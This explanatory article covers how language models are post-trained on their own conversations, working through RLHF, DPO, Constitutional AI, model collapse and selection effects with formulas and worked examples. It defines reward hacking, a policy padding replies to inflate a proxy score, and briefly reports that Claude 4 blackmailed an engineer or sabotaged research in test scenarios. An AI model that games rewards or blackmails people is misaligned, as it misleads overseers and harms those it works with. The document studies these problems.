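# Training Language Models on Their Own Conversations: Model Collapse, Reward Hacking and Distribution Drift

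## How does a language model come to be trained on its own conversations?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it written by people, and then train it to hold conversations as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Much of the text used in post-training now comes from language models, and some comes from the model being trained, a copy of it, or its predecessor. Self-generated dialogue means conversations, or single replies within them, from any of these last three sources.

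A model trained to copy all its own output would learn little. New information comes from selecting among its replies. A person, a trained scoring model or another language model picks the better ones, and training makes similar replies more probable. The result depends on who or what makes the selection, and on whether that judgement is still sound for the conversations the model produces after it has changed.

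### The training round

Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is a probability distribution over replies. The notation π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, where the prompt is the whole conversation so far. If a user asks for a cat name, a policy might answer Luna in 30 samples out of 100, Milo in 20 and Clytemnestra in 1. Training changes those frequencies, and the change is hard to see when reading one answer at a time.

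The simplest way to change how a model replies is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example replies and adjusts the model so that it gives each of them a higher probability. People may have written the examples, or the developer may have sampled them from the model itself and kept only the good ones.

In each round, the policy writes replies to a set of prompts, something scores the replies or selects among them, and the developer trains the policy on the outcome. The updated policy can then write the replies for the next round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the fully automated version as a closed loop of data acquisition, data selection and model optimisation, with automatic evaluation alongside. The paper counts the loop as self-improvement when it runs without continuing human annotation, even if separate scoring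 models take part.

### From preferences to a reward

Most methods of judging replies start from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then has the resulting model write two replies to each prompt and asks human labellers to pick the better one. The two replies, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Ordinary RLHF therefore uses self-generated text from the beginning, since the model writes all the replies and people supply the prompts and judgements.

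Labellers cannot read every reply that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The chance that a labeller prefers the first reply is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that reply's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the power of each reply's score.

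Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the reward model gives 1.7 to a reply with times for soft and hard yolks and 0.7 to a reply with a single time and no explanation. The exponentials of these scores are about 5.47 and 2.01, and the first is 73% of their sum, so the formula predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would choose the fuller reply. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the same probability as a function of only the difference between the scores, so scores of −4.3 and −5.3 would also give 73%. Differences of 0, 2 and 3 give 50%, 88% and 95%.

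Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the fuller egg reply and 1.31 if the labeller picks the terse one, and the larger loss leads to a larger adjustment. The data constrain only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. A score of 1.7 has no meaning on its own, because adding ten points to every reply about eggs would leave every prediction unchanged.

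### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the policy write replies, score them and reinforce the ones that score well. Nearly all such training subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>φ</sub> is the reward model's score, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood after SFT. The reward for a reply is its score minus a penalty that grows with how much likelier the reply has become than it was under the reference model. β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points. A reply that scores a full point above its rivals is therefore still well worth making more common, but a lead of a tenth of a point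 doesn't justify a tenfold increase.

The average difference of logarithms over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its reference. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the replies on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

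How strong a brake this is depends entirely on β. The best possible policy under the penalty has a known form, in which each reply's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. A one-point advantage multiplies a reply's odds relative to a rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Even in theory, such training cannot raise the probability of a reply to which the reference model gives zero probability, however well that reply would have scored.

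### Direct preference optimisation

Running a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop side by side is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it by solving the formula above for the score. A reply's score then equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the best policy makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, so that last term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss for one preference pair is

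$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred reply, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other one, *h*(*y*) is the logarithm of the ratio of π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*), and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 1 into 73%. In words: measure how far training has raised the preferred reply relative to the reference model, subtract the same measure for the rejected reply, and penalise the policy when the gap is small or has the wrong sign.

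Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves the probability of the other, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.63. The gradient (the direction and size of each adjustment) gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

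DPO as first published trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. A developer who wants another round samples new replies from the updated model, has them labeled, and trains the model on them.

### Where the conversations come from

In the most common kind of self-generated dialogue, already described, the policy writes one or more replies to each prompt on a fixed list. The user's side of the conversation is still written by humans, or at least does not change from round to round.

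A developer can also have the model criticise its own reply and rewrite it in light of the criticism, then train on the rewritten version. The purpose is to train on text that the model would not have written at the first attempt.

Two copies of the same model can write a whole conversation without any human turns. For example, a developer might instruct one copy to play a customer with a broken router and the other to play the support agent. Both speakers then share the same habits of phrase and gaps in knowledge. A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to play the human, and it need not be a copy of the model being trained. *PersonaForge* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the user and produced 6,300 conversations for fine-tuning two other companies' models.

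Finally, one model's output can become training data for its successor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this openly. According to *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude produces conversations, replies and rankings of possible replies that can go into training future versions of Claude. Here a round can last months, and the model that learns from the data has different weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) from the model that produced it.

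### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* procedure (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these sources. The researchers wanted to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without any human labels on which replies were harmful. They replaced the labels with sixteen short principles, the "constitution".

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not cautious, and with 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had written the other 140,335 after seeing a few examples. In one case, the user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app called VeryEasyHack, which it had made up. The researchers then appended an instruction to identify what was harmful or illegal in that answer, and the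 model wrote a critique saying that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be a crime. They next asked for a rewrite, and the model advised against the idea. The researchers deleted the critique and the first answer, and paired the rewrite with the original question to make a new training example.

They ran this cycle four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and produced about 730,000 revised replies. At first the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, so they showed it worked examples of both. They then used SFT to train a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's replies to 135,296 ordinary requests written by people. This stage moved the policy close to the desired behaviour so that the reinforcement learning that followed would need less exploration.

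In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, one of the sixteen principles, and the two replies as options (A) and (B). The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, such as 70% for (A) and 30% for (B), as the preference label, which preserved the feedback model's uncertainty. They combined these 182,831 machine-labelled pairs with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

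The reinforcement learning stage added nearly a million prompts written by models. People wrote about 14% of all the prompts in that stage and none of the replies. Human judgement entered through the principles, the worked examples and the helpfulness labels.

In the second stage, the same fine-tuned model wrote the pairs of replies used to train the reward model and served as the starting point for reinforcement learning, a choice that affects what can go wrong later. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helped, at least during the early phases, because the policy's replies would resemble those the reward model was trained on.

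### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human data was once the only workable source of good replies and reliable feedback, but that model-written data has replaced much of it because it is far cheaper and easier to revise. The ease of revision may matter as much as the price. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and many of them no longer fit when the developer changes the goal. With Constitutional AI, the developer can edit a written principle and have a model redo the labels.

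Another argument for training models on their own conversations is that human feedback is hard to scale. Yang and colleagues observe that expert annotators are scarce, and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches its supervisors. The second point supports AI supervision only under two conditions that Bai and colleagues had already set out. The supervisor's ability must keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor must stay faithful to what people intended.

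The third motive is to cover situations that are rare in existing data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of its data on safe conduct was ordinary chat, and almost none showed a model acting on its own with software tools. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's research in tests that placed it in invented workplaces and tempted it to do so. Archives of human conversations hold few examples of an AI system declining to blackmail someone, so the researchers had Claude write the missing material.

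Anthropic's most efficient dataset consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a scenario from a section of the company's constitution, now a long document about Claude's values, then writes the user's message and revises it. Next it drafts a reply, with an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant passage and rewrites the reply. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it, and its rate of misconduct in the tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate fell only to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit came from that step. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but it has since applied the techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

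This line of work has been continuous. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Anthropic account in which Claude wrote user messages about a character trait, answered them and ranked its own answers, which is close to what researchers call self-rewarding training. People are still involved, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material, and also lists crowd workers who choose between replies.

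### Where the round can fail

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when models are repeatedly trained on model-written data. In the cat example, Clytemnestra disappears first. Enough rounds of plain copying can cause collapse, even without a reward or a judge.

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is a more trusted score that stands for what people want. The proxy may come from a reward model or from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare replies. If labellers tended to prefer longer answers, a reward model may have learned to favour length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its replies. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, researchers call this overoptimisation.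 It can happen within a single round of training if the round runs long enough.

Distribution drift occurs when the training conversations become less like human ones, or less like those the reward model was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues describe a mild case in which user messages written by Claude tended to open with "Hi there", give the user's name, and be longer and better organised than what a hurried person would type. Drift is not always harmful, since training is meant to change the policy. It becomes harmful when the policy produces conversations that the judge scores inaccurately.

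Each failure has its own points of entry into the round:

1. People, stored logs or a model supply the user's turns.
   ← Distribution drift, if model-written turns replace human ones.
2. The policy writes replies.
   ← Model collapse, because a finite sample can miss rare replies altogether.
   ← Distribution drift, because the replies change whenever the policy does.
3. A reward model, an LLM judge or a person scores the replies.
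   ← Reward hacking, wherever the proxy reward is higher than the gold reward would justify.
4. The developer keeps the best replies, or weights them by score, and trains the policy on them.
   ← Model collapse again, if the selection favours one kind of reply.
   ← Reward hacking again, as training turns a lucky high score into a habit.
5. The updated policy, or its successor, starts the next round at step 1.
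   ← All three, because the new round starts from whatever the last one lost, learned or left behind.

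## Why does a model lose variety when it learns from its own text?

Suppose a developer trains a model on all of its own replies, without scoring or selecting them. The model loses variety, beginning with rare content, even though it is only learning to do what it already did.

### Rare replies disappear by chance

If a model uses a phrase in 1% of its replies, a sample of 100 replies has about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of not containing it. If the next model copies such a sample exactly, it gives the phrase a probability of zero, and sampling from that model can never bring the phrase back.

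The phrase also has a 26% chance of turning up at least twice, in which case the next model uses it at least twice as often. Averaged over many runs, its frequency stays at 1% however many rounds go by. But in each run its frequency drifts randomly until either no reply contains the phrase or every reply does, and about 99 runs in 100 end with none. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that exact copying from finite samples ends, with probability 1, in a model that gives a single reply, and that each reply's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency.

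The speed depends on the size of the sample. Let *V* be the probability that two replies drawn at random from the model differ. The new model is a copy of *n* sampled replies. Two draws from it land on the same sampled reply with probability 1/*n*, and then they are identical. Otherwise they amount to two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability *V*. So expected variety shrinks by the same factor every round:

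$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) V_t$$

Expected variety halves in 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, and in about 6,900 with 10,000 samples, which is far more rounds than a developer is likely to run.

That is less reassuring than it looks. Common replies dominate *V*, so *V* can stay almost the same while dozens of rare phrases disappear. Also, *n* should count only the replies in which a phrase could have appeared. If a consoling phrase belongs in answers about bereavement, and 40 of the 10,000 sampled replies are about bereavement, *n* for that phrase is 40.

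Taking more samples each round limits the loss of variety if the number grows fast enough. If a developer starts with 100 samples and doubles the number every round, the model loses only about 2% of its expected variety, however many rounds follow. If the developer instead adds 100 samples every round, the expected loss approaches 100%, but extremely slowly. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves a comparable result for two standard statistical models, which collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulated error stays bounded if the sample size in round *t* grows as *t*<sup>1+*s*</sup>, with *s* above zero.

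### Imperfect copying and cautious sampling

Besides sampling error, real models make fitting errors, which Shumailov and colleagues divide into two kinds. The first occurs when the model is unable to represent the data. Suppose that good answers to some question are either one line or a full page long, but the model can represent only a single typical length with some spread around it. It will write half-page answers that nobody gave, however much data it sees. The second occurs when the model could represent the data, but the training procedure or its objective leads it to learn a different distribution.

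Fitting error can help as well as harm. A language model usually gives a small probability to a phrase that is missing from its latest training sample but appeared in its earlier training data, so it can still produce that phrase. The same imperfect fit also lets it write things that no one would say, which the next model then learns.

Sampling settings also reduce variety, and more data cannot fix this. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words more likely and unlikely words less so. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares each word's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If one word has a 1% chance and the only alternative has 99%, the rarer word's chance falls to about 0.01%. If developers train a model on that output and sample at 0.5 again, the odds against the word rise to 96 million to one. A common alternative, top-*p* sampling, keeps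 only the most likely words that together make up a share *p* of the probability. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that cautious settings remove rare events from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

The effect can be very large. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a very small language model on short children's stories, then trained each later model only on stories the previous one had written. They scored each model by the logarithm of its perplexity on the original kind of story. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The first model's perplexity was about 6. The tenth model's was about 18 at temperature 1 and about 19,000 at temperature 0.3.

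Chance losses also differ from the others in having no consistent direction. If finite samples were the only cause, a stylistic habit would, on average, become neither more nor less common. When the same habits become more common in model after model, the cause must be the fitting or the sampling settings.

### The *Nature* experiments

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

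Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and fine-tuned the model on them. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, repeated the process for later models, and ran the whole sequence five times independently.

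With no original text kept, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28, a clear but moderate loss given that the model scored 115 before any fine-tuning. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain all of the difference.

The sample outputs are more alarming than the average scores. Given a passage on who designed medieval English church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant remarks about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, along with a small but growing share that it would never have produced. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity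 doubled.

Two features of the experiment matter for dialogue. First, the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so disfavors rare wording even without sampling error. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from finite samples. Second, the model wrote continuations of human-written prompts in every round. Post-training usually has a similar setup, and the human prompts did not prevent the decline here.

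### Adding to the original data instead of replacing it

In these experiments, each round's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens when the developer keeps all of it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, and sampled a new dataset of the same size after each round. They replaced the old data with the new dataset in one condition and added the new dataset to all the earlier data in the other.

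For the smallest model at temperature 1, replacement raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth model in the sequence. With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, to 1.74. The larger models showed the same pattern. Since accumulation also means more training data, the researchers ran a control in which the replacement set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. The loss still rose, to 2.18, so keeping the original data helped beyond the effect of added volume.

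Their explanation uses linear regression, a far simpler kind of model that predicts a number from *d* inputs. Each round adds *n* examples, whose labels carry random noise of variance σ². When data accumulate, the error of the *t*-th model is

$$E_t = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data present when it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/*i*². These terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. If each round's data replaces the earlier data instead, every round's noise counts in full, and the sum after *t* rounds is *t*. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

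| Model in the series | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The resampling example gives a similar result. If the developer keeps the original 100 replies and adds 100 more each round, the factor in round *t* changes from 1 − 1/*n* to 1 − 1/(*n*(*t* + 1)²). Over unlimited rounds, the total expected loss of variety is about 0.6%. The phrase can no longer vanish, because the reply containing it stays in the pool.

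However, rare details can become very scarce or go missing from the output even while average error stays within bounds. If cautious sampling keeps the phrase out of all the new text, its share falls from 1% to 0.1% once the pool is ten times its original size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something like this in a parallel experiment with pictures of faces. When data accumulated, their image model kept producing both men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories, even though it could still reproduce glasses when given a picture of them.

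### Strong model collapse

Six months later, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent collapse, they argue, and even 1% of synthetic data can cause it. They too begin with linear regression. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is approximately

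$$E \simeq \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\, c^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the share of them that are synthetic, and *c*² measures how far the rule that produced the synthetic labels is from the true one. More data shrinks only the first term, so the error stops falling at a floor unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

Even a 1% synthetic share limits how far the error can fall, but that limit may be well below anything a developer would notice. If σ² and *c*² are 1 and *d* is 100, a 1% share gives an error floor of 0.0001, and a developer would need a million examples before the ordinary error came down to that level. A 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which takes only 10,000 examples to reach, and a 50% share gives a floor of 0.25.

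Both papers can be right, because much of their disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without bound, and Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops improving as data are added. By the second definition, the accumulating series in the table has collapsed too. Its hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first, but 1.63 times the error. That much real data would have cut the error to roughly a hundredth. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term's conflicting definitions, finds inconsistent use even within single papers, including an early one that defines collapse in two ways and then proves a result that fits neither.

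The two results also assume different kinds of error. In the accumulation result, synthetic labels are wrong only because each model learned from limited, noisy data, so the errors are random and shrink as *n* grows. In the strong-collapse result, *c*² is a constant, so the synthetic data are wrong in the same direction no matter how much data there is. Self-generated dialogue has both kinds of error. Chance omissions resemble the random errors, while low-temperature sampling and a model's consistent biases produce errors more like the constant one. For these, the more pessimistic strong-collapse formula seems to fit better.

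Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed repeated mixing, in which every round combines fresh model output with a fixed share of real data. The error then keeps falling as the data grow, instead of levelling off. But in their simulations, which used the model output without selecting the better samples, the results were consistently worse than training on the real portion alone.

Their evidence from language models is weaker than their theorem. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on mixtures of an existing story collection and GPT-2's own imitations of it. When a moderate share of the text was synthetic, the model improved more slowly as they added data. They expected the improvement to level off eventually but did not observe this.

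### Changes in syntax and social bias

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) measures how the writing of five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, changes over repeated self-training. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts and trained on all of them, with no human data. By the end, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often. Question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passive verbs by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

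Liu proposes that a construction decays faster the more grammatical steps it requires. For example, a question needs its words in a particular order, while the word "however" can go almost anywhere. Across all five models, a feature's grammatical depth correlated with its rate of decay at 0.54, compared with 0.22 for how common it was to begin with. Fine-tuning on human text produced no such pattern. This is evidence that rarity alone doesn't determine what disappears, and the consistent direction suggests that fitting or sampling contributes as well as chance.

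The depth scale is less convincing. For GPT-2, the correlation was not statistically significant. Exclamation marks fell by 99%, even though they are as shallow as a feature can be. The scale also counts irregular past-tense verbs as deep and regular ones as shallow, a distinction most grammarians would find odd. The best-supported finding is that some features grow while others nearly vanish. Standard measures of sentence complexity rose during the decline, so they are poor indicators of it.

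Repeated training can also strengthen associations a model already has. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest, trained it on the results, and repeated this five times. On their main measure, the gap between how reliably the model identified men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, in line with existing stereotypes.

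Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved. By the fifth round, however, MMLU had dropped from 42 to 32, an obvious decline. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may mean only that the text had become easier to predict. When they used a different prompting method, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it started, as the model grew worse at the task overall.

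They also tried restarting each round from the base model, so that only the data carried over. MMLU then fell by 3 points instead of 10, but the gap still reached 17.9. Restarting seems to protect general ability much better than it protects against bias already in the text.

### From running text to dialogue

None of these experiments trained a chat assistant. The accumulation and strong-collapse studies trained their language models from scratch on stories, and the others continued training existing models on encyclopaedia text, free-running prose or biographies. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) studied supervised fine-tuning because earlier work had focused on pretraining, and it found no consensus in the literature on whether model-written data cause collapse.

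The resampling argument applies equally to dialogue, since it does not depend on what the text is, but the speed of decline can differ. Several things can limit the loss of variety in a chat model. It starts from broad pretraining, which gives it many chances to recover a phrase that one sample missed. Its prompts usually come from people, which keeps the range of topics wide, and developers run few rounds. However, a fine-tuning set may hold only a handful of replies to any one kind of question, so the relevant *n* can be tiny and the decline faster.

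The kind of variety a model loses may also depend on how it is trained. *No Model Required* (2026) summarises earlier work on repeated fine-tuning in which variety fell in proportion to the synthetic share, variety of syntax fell fastest, and creative tasks suffered most. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) notes that, in the same line of work, variety of meaning suffered less than variety of wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for ordinary post-training, where variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety, because rewarding correct answers favoured the dominant solution method. That process involves selection, so it differs from collapse by plain copying, but the result suggests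 that a chat model can keep varying its words while its ideas converge.

Some of this narrowing is deliberate. An assistant that stops producing a wrong method loses variety but gains quality. The harmful case is closer to what *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes, where a model repeatedly trains on its own instruction data and its already strong skills improve while its weak ones get worse. The average score across all tasks could stay flat through much of this, but users who depend on the weak skills would notice the decline.

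### Human data, accumulation and provenance

Keeping human data in the mixture is the best-supported of the proposed safeguards. It limited the damage in the *Nature* experiment, and in the strong-collapse formula the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so cutting that share from 50% to 10% lowers the floor by a factor of 25. But retained data can protect only what they contain, and a set of 500 human conversations has a 95% chance of missing a given phrase that people use once in 10,000 conversations. The protection also depends on which part of the conversation is human. In Constitutional AI, people wrote the ordinary requests but a model wrote the replies, so the human text did more to preserve the range of questions than the range of answers.

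The outside text that keeps a model stable does not always have to be written by humans. The accumulation experiments used TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as "real" data. This fixed body of text from outside the loop was enough to keep the loss down, though a model that relies on it will learn little that TinyStories lacks.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends the point to groups of models that learn from one another. In their theory, a model can learn entirely from other models without collapsing, provided that each of its sources traces back to stable data. A model can also collapse even if it receives real data directly, when another of its sources learns only from itself. For a developer who gets synthetic conversations from others, both the overall mixture and the history of each supplier's data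 matter.

Accumulating data is easy and sound in theory, but it suits post-training poorly because developers run new rounds to change the policy. If early replies were too long or too agreeable, training on the accumulated data keeps reinforcing those faults after later rounds have corrected them. A sensible compromise is to keep the original human data permanently and discard synthetic data from old rounds. The experiments with a fixed human share support this compromise better than the accumulation theorem does, because the theorem assumes the developer keeps everything.

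Provenance filtering means tracking where each text came from and removing or limiting what models wrote. This is straightforward for text generated inside a training loop, because the developer can label it. It is harder for text from outside. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that annotations developers bought as human work have included model output.

Filtering out a model's own text also has a theoretical limit. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, and reveals examples of it one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only valid strings that it has not yet seen. In the replay version, the opponent may also feed back the generator's own earlier outputs, including its mistakes. If the generator ignores everything it has already written, it can lose real evidence,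 because the opponent can wait until the generator writes a valid string and only then present that string as a genuine example.

Whether replay matters depends on what the generator has to guarantee. If it must succeed after a fixed number of examples that is the same for every possible language, replay makes no difference, because the generator can restrict its outputs at first, so that few of its own strings can come back as misleading examples, and then proceed as usual. If the number may depend on the language, a generator can handle some collections of languages without replay but not with it. If the generator must commit to a whole language containing only valid strings, replay can make it fail even when there are finitely many candidate languages. Racca and colleagues note that their successful strategies resemble data cleaning, watermarking (marking a model's output so that software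 can recognise it later) and output filtering.

The game assumes a hostile opponent and requires only that the generator produce valid new strings. A generator could win while using only a small part of the language, so the theory does not guarantee variety. Its practical lesson is that a filter that removes any text resembling what a model might say will also remove some human writing, because people now write some of the same sentences that models write.

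## Does keeping only the best conversations prevent the decline?

Keeping only the best conversations can improve quality while still reducing variety. A model that trains on everything it writes loses variety because chance can remove any rare phrase. Developers usually score the replies and keep the good ones instead, so fewer errors reach the next round. But selection also pushes the model every round towards whatever the judge scores highly, which would reduce variety even with unlimited samples and perfect copying.

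### How selection compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive the effect for an idealised model that reproduces its training data exactly. Their motivating example is image generators that offer users several pictures to choose from, but the same mathematics applies to text. In each round, the model writes *K* replies to a prompt, and a chooser picks one. The probability of picking a given reply is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that reply's reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to *K*. The next model trains only on the chosen replies.

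When *K* is very large, a reply's share of the picks is its share of the model's output, times *e* to the power of its reward, divided by the average of that exponential over all replies:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* in round *t*. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Each round multiplies the odds of reply *a* against reply *b* by *e* to the power of the difference in their rewards, and after *t* rounds

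$$\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\; e^{\,t\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Suppose a model answers half of all requests for advice with a recommendation and half with a question about the user's situation, and the recommendations score 0.5 higher. This is a mild preference, since a chooser comparing one of each would pick the recommendation 62 times in 100. After one round, recommendations make up 62% of the answers, and after five rounds 92%. After ten rounds the odds are *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148 to 1, and recommendations make up 99.3%. The model now asks a question less than 1% of the time, although the chooser would still prefer the question in 38 comparisons out of 100.

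The result has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/*t*. Ten rounds of selection and plain supervised fine-tuning therefore lead to the same policy as RLHF with β at 0.1. A developer can optimise a reward quite hard without reinforcement learning, and each extra round is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

The speed depends on how the developer selects replies. If the chooser sees only two replies at a time, recommendations reach about 93% after ten rounds instead of 99.3%. If the developer always keeps the top-scoring reply out of four, a reply with the question is kept only when all four contain it. That happens for 1 prompt in 16 in the first round and about 1 in 65,000 in the second.

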